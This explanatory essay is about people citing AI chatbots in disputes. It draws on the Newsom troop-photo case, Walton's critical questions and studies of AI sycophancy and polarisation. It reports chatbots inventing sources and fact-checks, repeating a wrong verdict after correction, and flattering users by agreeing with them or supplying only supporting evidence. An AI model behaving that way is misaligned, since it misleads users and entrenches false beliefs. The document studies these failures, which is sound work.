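# When both sides of an argument cite AI

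## What it means to argue by citing an AI, and how often people do it

An AI-sourced claim is a statement that someone presents in an argument as credible because an AI system produced it. The system is usually a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X. People have long cited doctors, newspapers and encyclopedias in arguments. A chatbot is in some respects another such source, but it answers anyone, on nearly any subject, within seconds, and two people on opposite sides of a dispute can both get support from it.

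In June 2025, people cited AI in an argument over two photographs. Protests against immigration raids had begun in Los Angeles, and President Donald Trump had sent in the National Guard. On June 9, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted pictures on X of service members asleep on a crowded floor and accused Trump of sending them without food, water or a place to sleep. In one of the earliest replies, a user asked why the pictures were so grainy and attached a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer. The answer wrongly placed the scene at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan and attributed the picture to DVIDS, the US military's public image archive, with a posting date of August 22, 2021. Other users repeated the claim and accused Newsom of blaming Trump for something that had happened under Joe Biden. Grok gave the same false origin in replies under the photographs.

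The pictures were real and new. PolitiFact's fact-check *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) found that the San Francisco Chronicle had first published them on June 9. Searches of DVIDS turned up no match, and reverse image searches found no earlier copy. The Pentagon also confirmed that the photographs were real, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fake videos, photos turn Los Angeles protests into hotbed of misinformation*, but by then the activist Laura Loomer had told 1.7 million followers that Newsom's picture was AI-made.

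Newsom's defenders could cite the same chatbot, Grok. The Daily Dot's *Being forced to sleep on the floor* records that when a user asked Grok about the post, it replied that the images "are real" and gave the Chronicle as the source. The reply also stated as fact Newsom's charge that the troops lacked proper food and water, which two pictures of sleeping men could not prove. The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles* describes Grok giving the Afghan origin first and the correct one later. So for a while, a critic and a supporter of Newsom could each have quoted Grok accurately against the other.

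The user with the screenshot then ran a reverse image search, found the Chronicle's article and took the claim back: "It is now clear that this was not in Afghanistan!"

### Giving a reason and citing a source

Someone arguing about those photographs could give a reason, such as that the Chronicle published them on June 9 and a search finds no older copy. This bears directly on the question, and a listener can check it without trusting the speaker. Or they could cite ChatGPT, saying that it had traced the photographs to Kabul. The strength of that argument depends on whether ChatGPT is reliable on such questions.

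Deference means believing a claim because a trusted source asserts it, without judging the reasons oneself. It is not always easy to distinguish from weighing reasons, because a cited answer can contain reasons. ChatGPT's answer named an archive and a date. A reader who searched the archive was testing a reason, while a reader who reposted the screenshot was deferring. Deference is not foolish in general, since nobody can personally check most of what they know about medicine or the climate.

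Logic textbooks used to file appeals to authority under fallacies. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of a career arguing that many of them are reasonable, provided that they stay open to challenge. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets out the pattern, which he calls the scheme for argument from expert opinion. Slightly reworded, it runs:

- E is an expert in subject S, and proposition A belongs to S.
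- E asserts A.
- Therefore A is true.

Walton treats the conclusion as defeasible, meaning that it holds for now but new information can overturn it. He uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways this can happen. A rebutter gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutter only shows that the premises don't support it. In Pollock's example of an undercutter, an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red, but then one learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

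In the Los Angeles dispute, the Chronicle's publication date was a rebutter, meaning evidence against the Kabul story itself. The familiar retort that chatbots make things up is an undercutter. It removes one support for the Kabul story but doesn't show where the photographs came from.

Walton attaches six critical questions to the scheme. Asking one suspends the argument until its proponent answers adequately, though he concedes that some questions need evidence behind them to have this effect. People are reluctant to ask them. Experts have what psychologists call a halo effect, and Walton observes that a clever arguer can exploit it by making anyone who questions the expert look presumptuous. He argued in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) that challenging scientific opinion has become as hard as questioning religious authority once was. Whether chatbots have the same kind of halo is an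 empirical question. Darren Linvill, who studies online media at Clemson University, thought they did. When The Hill asked him about the photographs, he said that people tend to trust technology, especially when it gives them an answer they want to believe.

### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

Some of Walton's questions fit a chatbot oddly, and to see why it helps to know how the answer comes about. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, takes in a stretch of text and computes a score for every word or word-fragment ("token") that might come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

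$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Take two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1 the better one comes up about 73% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99%. A single early token (say, the name of a city) can then steer everything after it, because the model computes each later token from the text so far.

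Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the text that the model continues. This helps a lot when the right page exists. There was little to find when the Chronicle's story was a few hours old, which may be part of why Grok's later replies about the photographs were better than its first ones.

The same question can therefore get different answers, as happened during another conflict that same month. A user on X posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented it as Tel Aviv's, and challenged doubters to check it with Grok. Grok contradicted him. Other users still asked Grok about the video 353 times, and *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (DFRLab, 2025) covers the 312 replies they got. Some replies denied the damage and others confirmed it, occasionally within the same minute. Some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before a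 Community Note (a correction that X users write and rate) appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. DFRLab did not separate the effects of chance, wording and new search results, but whatever the cause, anyone who disliked the first answer had a fair chance of getting a different one by asking again.

Wording also affects models' answers in a more systematic way. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how language models respond when told that a person with a stated level of expertise has endorsed a particular answer. Accuracy rose when the endorsed answer was right and fell when it was wrong, in proportion to the endorser's claimed expertise. When a high-ranking source endorsed a wrong answer, the models also became more confident in the error. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were about as susceptible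 as the rest. So a user who writes "my professor says it's X, is that right?" is more likely to hear X than one who asks without mentioning the professor's view.

A related tendency is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with or validates its user regardless of the facts. This probably arises in part because developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. If a chatbot tends to agree with whoever is using it, two opponents can ask it what they believe is the same question and both be told they are right.

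### Walton's six questions, put to a chatbot

Walton's expertise question is "How credible is E as an expert source?" A human expert can point to professional training and a track record. A chatbot has only a track record, which varies enormously with the task and the version. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), a paper by argumentation researchers, raises a more basic objection. It argues that language models echo whatever is popular enough in their training data, so the way they are built commits them to the fallacy of treating popularity as truth. That seems too strong for a chatbot that looks things up and can work through a problem, but it does fit cases where the model has only its memory to go on and a false story is common.

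The field question, whether E's expertise covers the subject at hand, is harder for a chatbot to pass than it seems. A cardiologist will usually decline to give an opinion on a photograph from Kabul, but chatbots seldom decline questions outside their expertise. When NPR (2025) sent several chatbots images that supposedly showed the Israel-Iran war, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini correctly replied that one image was not from the current conflict, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. Anthropic's Claude replied that it could not authenticate the material either way. Claude's was the only one of the three answers without a mistake, but neither side of an argument could use it as support.

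Walton's opinion question is what exactly E asserted that implies A. Asking it exposes misquotation when the source is a person, and it exposes more problems when the source is a chatbot, because shared screenshots often leave out the prompt. The claim can also become broader as people repeat it. One widely shared video relied on a chatbot's analysis of one of the two Los Angeles photographs, but its narrator spoke of "those images".

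Walton's next question is about trustworthiness: "Is E personally reliable as a source?" His sub-questions include whether the source is biased, honest and conscientious. Personal reliability is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no reputation to lose and is under no oath. But its owner sets its instructions, and it may be biased toward the person asking. A juror can learn who is paying an expert witness. To make a similar check on a chatbot, a bystander on social media would need to see its instructions and the whole conversation, and rarely sees either.

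The consistency question is whether other experts agree. With a chatbot, the first thing to check is whether it agrees with itself, and the airport video shows how badly it can fail that test. Citing a person by name works tolerably well because anyone who asks Dr Smith will hear much the same thing, whereas Grok's next answer may differ. ChatGPT and Grok both placed the photographs in Afghanistan, but this did not help, since agreement between two sources adds evidence only if their errors are unrelated.

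The last question, the backup evidence question, is whether the assertion rests on evidence. Chatbots differ in the support they offer when users disagree with them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines such replies from 14 models and sorts the support into four kinds: bare assertion, reasoning, an appeal to unnamed authority, and a named source such as a public health agency. A named source is the best of these for a reader who checks it. ChatGPT's answer about the photographs named one. *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) reports that staff at the fact-checking site Lead Stories looked through all 78 images on DVIDS labelled "Afghanistan Evacuation" from August 22, 2021, and found neither photograph.

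Specific detail makes an invented answer more convincing to a reader who does not check it. In October 2025 Grok told users for days that the television channel MSNBC was passing off an aerial shot from 2017 as new, and cited "multiple fact-checks" and a Community Note. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*, published by That's Nonsense, reported that the footage was new, the fact-checks did not exist and the note was only a proposal. By then several politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, had accused MSNBC of lying.

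Together, these questions test contestability, the practical ability of an opponent or onlooker to question a claim, inspect its grounds and get it corrected. A claim can do well on some of these and badly on others. The Kabul claim did well on all three, since anyone could search the archive and the woman who had posted the claim retracted it. In March 2026, by contrast, X's head of product publicly told Grok to revise a wrong verdict on a video from Tehran, but Grok repeated the verdict, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

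### How often people do it

Surveys measure how many people use chatbots, but not how often people cite them in arguments. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter of adults use them daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Fewer people use them for news. The 2026 Digital News Report, an annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 10% do so weekly, up from 7%, according to the University of Oxford's announcement. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 33% of those who use chatbots for news use them to check whether a news source is reliable. This is close to citing a chatbot in an argument, but people may also check a source when they aren't arguing with anyone.

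Better evidence comes from X, because the arguments there are public. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of X users a day ask Grok to fact-check something they have seen on the platform. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) give the fullest description of how people use Grok there. Between August 15 and November 17, 2025, they collected 500 English-language conversations a day, spread over the hours in proportion to Grok's traffic. The resulting 41,735 chains of posts each include Grok's reply, the post that prompted it and, if they existed, the post above that and the one that began the thread.

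Two of the researchers read 1,002 chains closely and identified ten roles that Grok plays for its users. They then had Google's Gemini, a language model, assign one role to every chain in the full set. On 99 test chains that people had labelled, Gemini's agreement with their labels was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The commonest role was Oracle, plain question-answering, at 34.6%. The next three all concern contested claims:

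| Role | What the user is doing | Share of chains |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Asking Grok to back the user's own side, often against another user | 19.4% |
| Adversary | Arguing with Grok, or facing a Grok reply that favours an opponent | 12.2% |
| Truth Arbiter | Asking Grok to rule on whether a disputed claim is true | 11.2% |

Together they make up 42.8%. Mei and colleagues also counted an average of about 8,500 English-language Grok replies an hour, or about 204,000 a day. If the sample is representative, about 87,000 of those daily replies were part of a dispute over what is true.

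Some users opened with phrases that suggested the answer they wanted, such as "isn't it the case that", and some quoted an old Grok post instead of asking a new question. One kept asking for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists in an ongoing public argument. The Advocate role was most common among users with political profiles, at 31.4% in a cluster that the researchers labelled "Political Identity Conflicts" and 30.5% in "Patriotism and Conservatism". *@GrokSet* (2026), a separate collection of exchanges with Grok, also raises the concern that people treat language models as authoritative arbiters in political debates.

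Many of the human coders' disagreements were over whether a user wanted information or support for an argument. That is the distinction between Oracle and Advocate, so the 19.4% could be considerably higher or lower. And because each chain gets a single role, the shares can't be used to tell how many threads had Grok on both sides.

Mei and colleagues also report "little sycophantic behavior" from Grok, by which they mean agreeing with users who are wrong. Grok often held its position, but it apologised and changed its answer when it had relied on a source it later judged biased. This is an impression from reading conversations, and they did not measure a rate. A chatbot may also behave differently in front of an audience than in a private chat.

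Hardly anyone sees most of these replies. Two days after posting, the median Grok reply had 20 views, while the posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304. This is partly because users typically called on Grok nearly eight hours after the thread began, when most readers had left. Any effect that AI-sourced claims have on X is therefore mostly on the few people arguing. The exceptions are the cases that make the news, where someone copies an answer from its thread and posts it under a governor's post or into a senator's feed.

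This evidence covers one chatbot, Grok, on one platform, in English, over three months. In a March 2026 survey of 2,021 American adults by Ipsos (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, 5% had used Grok in the past week, against 31% for ChatGPT. Most people who consult a chatbot during a disagreement presumably do so in private and then bring the answer back to a family chat or a meeting themselves, as the first poster of the Kabul screenshot did. Those arguments leave no public record to sample. People may also pick the chatbot that suits their politics, which would not show up in a study of one chatbot.

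What the practice does to argument is in dispute, and four views are worth testing:

1. Each side gets the expert it wants, and grows more certain or more extreme in the view it began with.
2. Onlookers who watch machine authorities contradict each other come to doubt things that specialists know perfectly well.
3. The citation takes the place of the reasoning, so that people quote an answer and stop working through the question.
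4. A machine that both sides consult gives them much the same facts and brings them closer together.

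## First view: each side gets the expert it wants and grows more certain

In a trial, each side can hire its own expert, and the two experts often contradict each other. On the first view, chatbots give everyone with a phone an expert of their own. Each person in a dispute consults a chatbot that sounds knowledgeable, hears that they are right, and goes back to the argument with a firmer or more extreme opinion.

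Psychologists have measured how far expert witnesses lean toward the side that pays them and have partly explained why.

### Why hired experts disagree

Lawyers may look for experts who already hold convenient opinions, or experts who start out neutral may drift toward whoever hired them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. Trial records can't easily separate these two causes, because either one would make the findings of the prosecution's experts harsher on average. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that only an experiment can separate them.

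They had run one with two colleagues, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers offered the experts free training in two instruments for assessing sex offenders, on condition that they came back some weeks later to score case files for pay. The PCL-R scores psychopathic traits from 0 to 40 and leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgement. The Static-99 estimates the risk of reoffending in a more standardised way. When the experts returned, each was randomly assigned to meet a lawyer who claimed to work for the prosecution or one who claimed to work for the defence. The lawyer gave a 15-minute talk from that side's standpoint. Everyone then scored the same files, and only four people guessed that the job was fake.

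Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that on all three main cases the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of those pairs the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, whereas ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The Static-99 scores differed in the same direction, but less. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large given that the experts spent only about 15 minutes with a lawyer.

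*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that not every expert drifted toward the side that hired them, and that hardly any thought they had done so themselves. When the researchers later sent out the scores, older and newer experts suspected each other.

Random assignment rules out selection as the cause of these differences, but selection also happens, partly because experts choose which sides to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which sides they would work for in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but refuse the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 68% did. Nobody refused only the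 defence. So experts have already sorted themselves a little before a defence lawyer chooses one, though the 9% is just 18 people.

Later experiments suggest that allegiance is less automatic than the 2013 result implied. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people with relevant training a summary of a child abuse case and told them that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly by employer, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence that undermined the child's statement than those working for the prosecution side. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing parties produced no allegiance. Allegiance seems to require room for judgement, and it can affect which evidence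 an expert stresses without changing the expert's conclusion.

### Selection and drift in chatbots

A person who consults a chatbot can benefit from both. Selection is much cheaper than in court. If a chatbot gives the right answer 80% of the time and its errors vary at random between attempts, someone who is wrong has a 20% chance of hearing that they are right. Asking up to three times and keeping the first answer they like raises the chance to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. They can also switch to another chatbot or word the question to favor their view.

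In chatbots, the counterpart of drift is sycophancy. An expert can't develop an allegiance without knowing who is paying, and a chatbot needs a similar cue. Users often state their view, and the conversation may reveal it even when they don't. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which chatbots that stored details about a user became more likely to agree with the user or mirror their views. *AI Pandering* audits ChatGPT and Grok for this kind of adaptation to a user's politics.

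Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often 11 language models and people endorsed users' actions. Across several kinds of request, the models did so 49% more often. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The voters had found the poster at fault in all 2,000 cases, but the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of them on average. The voters, like the models, had only the poster's account, so one-sided information doesn't explain the difference.

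The comparison with court experts is limited because a hired expert's job is to convince a judge or jury, while a chatbot's main audience is usually the person using it. Whether the expert makes the client more certain matters little in court. Allegiance research can therefore help explain why two sides might get different answers, but finding out whether those answers entrench them requires experiments on users.

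### What agreement does to the user

The most direct evidence on political opinions comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans in all. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm one group's views and question another's. A third group talked with GPT-4o as it normally behaves, and a control group discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

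*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that conversations with the agreeable chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot reduced certainty, and it lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. These shifts are modest, but the conversations were brief and concerned gun control, on which people hold firm opinions.

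The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy makes opinions more extreme. Some chatbots offered facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Participants who got facts supporting their views ended up more extreme than those who got facts opposing them. When the chatbots offered no facts, whether they agreed or disagreed made no detectable difference to extremity. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed opinions. This resembles Otzipka and Volbert's result, in which allegiance affected the weighing of evidence but not the overall rating.

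Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots, which is the selection effect again. They also considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. If people judge bias this way, they will apply Walton's question about a source's trustworthiness mainly to the chatbot that contradicts them.

Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit voters had blamed the poster, then read either a sycophantic reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants who got sycophantic responses felt more "in the right" than the others, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change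 their own behaviour, by 28%, 21% and 10%.

The live conversations, which are the closest to ordinary use, had the smallest effects. A 10% drop in willingness to make amends is about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants whose chatbot had been critical apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had been sycophantic.

Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but their judgement of the quarrel shifted about as much either way. The shift was larger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

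These experiments can't tell us how consulting an agreeable chatbot compares with consulting nothing, a comparison that matters for the first view. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what the participant had done, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, in part because participants often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

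### Two people at 60% and 40%

A small calculation shows what the first view requires. Anna thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and Ben thinks it is 40% likely. Each asks a chatbot, and each hears that they are right, so Anna's answer is "true" and Ben's is "false". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

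Anna's odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. If she takes the chatbot to be right 80% of the time, the answer "true" is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false (0.8 against 0.2). Her new odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of about 86%. By the same reasoning, Ben drops to about 14%. They started 20 points apart and are now more than 70 points apart, though both did the arithmetic correctly.

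Now suppose they know that half the time the chatbot simply agrees with whoever is asking, and otherwise answers with 80% accuracy. Anna would hear "true" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is only 1.5, so she moves to about 69%, and Ben to about 31%. If Anna heard "false" instead, that answer would still carry its full weight, because the chatbot contradicts her only when it isn't simply agreeing with her. She should then fall to about 27%.

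Finally, they compare answers. If the errors in the two answers are independent, Ben's answer counts against the claim exactly as much as Anna's counted for it.

| What Anna and Ben assume and see | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 60% | 40% |
| Own answer, taken as 80% accurate | 86% | 14% |
| Own answer, knowing the chatbot agrees half the time | 69% | 31% |
| The same, after comparing both answers | 60% | 40% |

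Comparing answers would also bring them back to 60% and 40% if they knew nothing about sycophancy, since a factor of 4 and a factor of ¼ cancel. This is a difficulty for the first view, because people who cite chatbots at each other do see the other side's answer. They would stay entrenched only if they believed their own chatbot and discounted their opponent's. Rathje and colleagues' finding about perceived bias suggests that many people would do so, but the chatbot in that study challenged participants directly and was not quoted by an opponent.

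Sycophancy also makes such standoffs more common. If Anna and Ben each got an independent answer from a chatbot that is 80% accurate and never flatters, both would hear that they are right 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). With the one that automatically agrees half the time, that rises to 54% (0.9 × 0.6).

### Rational users and long conversations

Anna and Ben each got one answer. Two papers from February 2026 work out what happens to a user who reasons correctly through many rounds.

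In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as a way of choosing examples. The user has seen some data $d_0$, forms a hypothesis $h^*$ and tells the chatbot about it. An impartial chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws an example $d_1$ from the world as it would be if $h^*$ were true. The user assumes that the example is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might bring and the examples they might get, the result is

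$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Users learn nothing on average, but each becomes surer of whatever view they started with, even without stubbornness or wishful thinking. Suppose the original evidence makes one explanation 60% likely and its rival 40%. After enough rounds, about 60 users in 100 will be nearly certain of the first and about 40 will be nearly certain of the second, regardless of which is true.

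Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle adapted from the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got a new sequence from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12, the sequence is a genuine example of the rule but doesn't expose the mistake.

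| Sequences the chatbot supplied | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's own choice, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth condition, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants but none about the sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That is twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot, though few people succeeded in either group. This result would fit with Rathje's third experiment if the compliments do less harm than the choice of evidence.

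The other paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about people who come to hold bizarre beliefs after long conversations, but its model applies to any yes-or-no question. A simulated user starts out 50% sure of each answer. In each round she states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current beliefs. The bot privately sees two facts, each pointing toward the truth with probability 0.6. With probability π it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just stated and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

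This almost never happened with an impartial bot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic, and even π = 0.1 raised the rate significantly. The cause is a feedback loop in which the user states an opinion by chance early on, the bot responds with supporting evidence, and the user becomes more likely to state the same opinion in the next round.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they barred the bot from inventing anything, so it could only choose which true fact to mention. This lowered the rate, but it stayed above the impartial bot's. Second, they made the user aware that the bot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how much. This helped a great deal, especially against a very sycophantic bot, which is easier to detect. When they combined the remedies, the truthful bot misled the informed user more often than the bot that could invent facts,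 probably because selective truths are harder to detect than constant fabrication.

The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" needs some care, because the naive user, who does badly in the simulations, gets the arithmetic right but wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial. The informed user has a correct model of how the bot works, which limits how often she can be misled. Averaged over the bots she considers possible, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, however long she talks. Chandra and colleagues reply, fairly, that a small rate across a billion users is still a lot of people. But such a small rate would be a weak explanation for entrenchment in ordinary disputes, so the first view depends on most users being closer to the naive user.

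It also depends on how often chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study, SycEval, for measurements of π between 50% and 70%. That range is probably too high here because, as Iyer explains, SycEval also counted cases in which a chatbot gave way to a user who was right. Chatbots abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases, a figure Batista and Griffiths quote. If Anna and Ben's chatbot agreed automatically 15% of the time, it would tell both of them they are right in about 27% of disputes, half as often as in the example above.

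In both papers, users hear only from a chatbot, never from an opponent. An opponent with a differently biased chatbot might supply the facts that the first chatbot left out.

### Ordinary chatbots, and what happens later

Researchers usually produce sycophancy by instructing a chatbot to agree, and ordinary chatbots may behave differently. According to Iyer, GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity in Rathje's first experiment, although the researchers had predicted that it would. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic scored higher on both agreement and flattery than every other model tested. The paper also found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

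Two results point the other way. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the 10% and 25% effects may be close to those people experience outside the study, though the qualification about the critical comparison still applies. In the number puzzle, ordinary GPT-5.1 raised confidence by 5.4 points. Batista and Griffiths call this statistically equivalent to the 9.5 points from the chatbot instructed to confirm, but their test would have treated any difference under about 11 points as equivalent. A safer reading is that the ordinary chatbot raised confidence somewhat, perhaps less than the instructed one, on a low-stakes puzzle where nobody had an opinion to defend.

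The experiments may differ because of what people asked for. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel wants support or advice, and the chatbot readily agrees with them. On gun control, a chatbot that hasn't been told to take a side may well give both. If so, the first view is better supported for family arguments than for political ones, unless the user asks for arguments for their own side, as the people in Grok's Advocate role did.

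These experiments also measured opinions right after a single conversation, and a shift of two or three points could fade by the next morning or build up over months of use. One of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, followed people for three weeks. By the end, users were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. This finding concerns relationships and does not show that anyone's opinions hardened, but it suggests that people who use such a chatbot may come to rely more on the adviser least likely to contradict them.

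*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that AI-assisted discussion on social media drives people apart through affirmation, while human discussion does so through confrontation. But a trend across a platform doesn't show what happens when two particular people each consult a chatbot and then argue.

To test that, an experiment would send both sides to their chatbots first and then let them talk. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. Participants talked with a chatbot before discussing an issue with other people, and those whose chatbot had opposed their views changed their opinions more than those whose chatbot had reinforced them. If they were like Rathje's participants, most would probably have chosen the reinforcing chatbot.

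## Second view: conflicting authorities create doubt where there was knowledge

Most people who come across an argument online aren't taking part in it. On the second view, these onlookers are the main victims when both sides cite a chatbot. They see one AI answer that affirms a claim and another that denies it, and they conclude that nobody knows. That conclusion is about right if specialists are divided, but harmful if they settled the question long ago.

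Some of the doubt would be healthy, because someone who trusts Grok less after watching it contradict itself has learned something true about its reliability. For the second view to be right, doubt must also spread from the chatbots to the subject, so that the onlooker stops believing things that specialists know and could demonstrate. Cigarette companies spent decades trying to produce that kind of doubt.

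### The tobacco industry's method

In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers reported that mice developed malignant tumours when painted with cigarette tar. On December 14, 1953, the heads of most of the big American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts that they agreed to fight the evidence through public relations. Their adviser, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. That year it sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

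The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed this campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), using documents that lawsuits made public in the 1990s. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) summarises their findings. The industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks when the campaign began. The companies gained from every year in which the question seemed open, so the committee didn't have to show that cigarettes were safe.

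People in the industry admitted this in private. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the line "Doubt is our product" from a 1969 proposal by the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In a 1972 memo, also quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer, a publicist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

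Some of the research the industry supported was good. The committee backed the work of Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had convincing evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer. But every additional cause of lung cancer made the case against cigarettes look less clear to the public.

### Telling a manufactured controversy from a real one

Other industries and movements copied the method, which the rhetoric scholar Leah Ceccarelli calls manufactured controversy. In an essay quoted in Women's Bioethics Blog's *Manufactroversy* (2008), she defines this as a case where "significant disagreement doesn't exist inside the scientific community", but someone successfully invents it for a public audience to achieve specific political ends. Her examples are global warming skepticism, the denial in South Africa that HIV causes AIDS, and the campaign to have schools "teach the controversy"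 over evolution. Her later article *Manufactured scientific controversy* compares the three and finds that the promoters exploit norms of balance and appeals to democratic values. It is hard to argue against hearing both sides without sounding like a censor.

One objection is that the word "manufactured" makes it easy to dismiss anyone who disagrees with the majority. Specialists have sometimes agreed on things that were false, and the first people to say so were bound to be in the minority.

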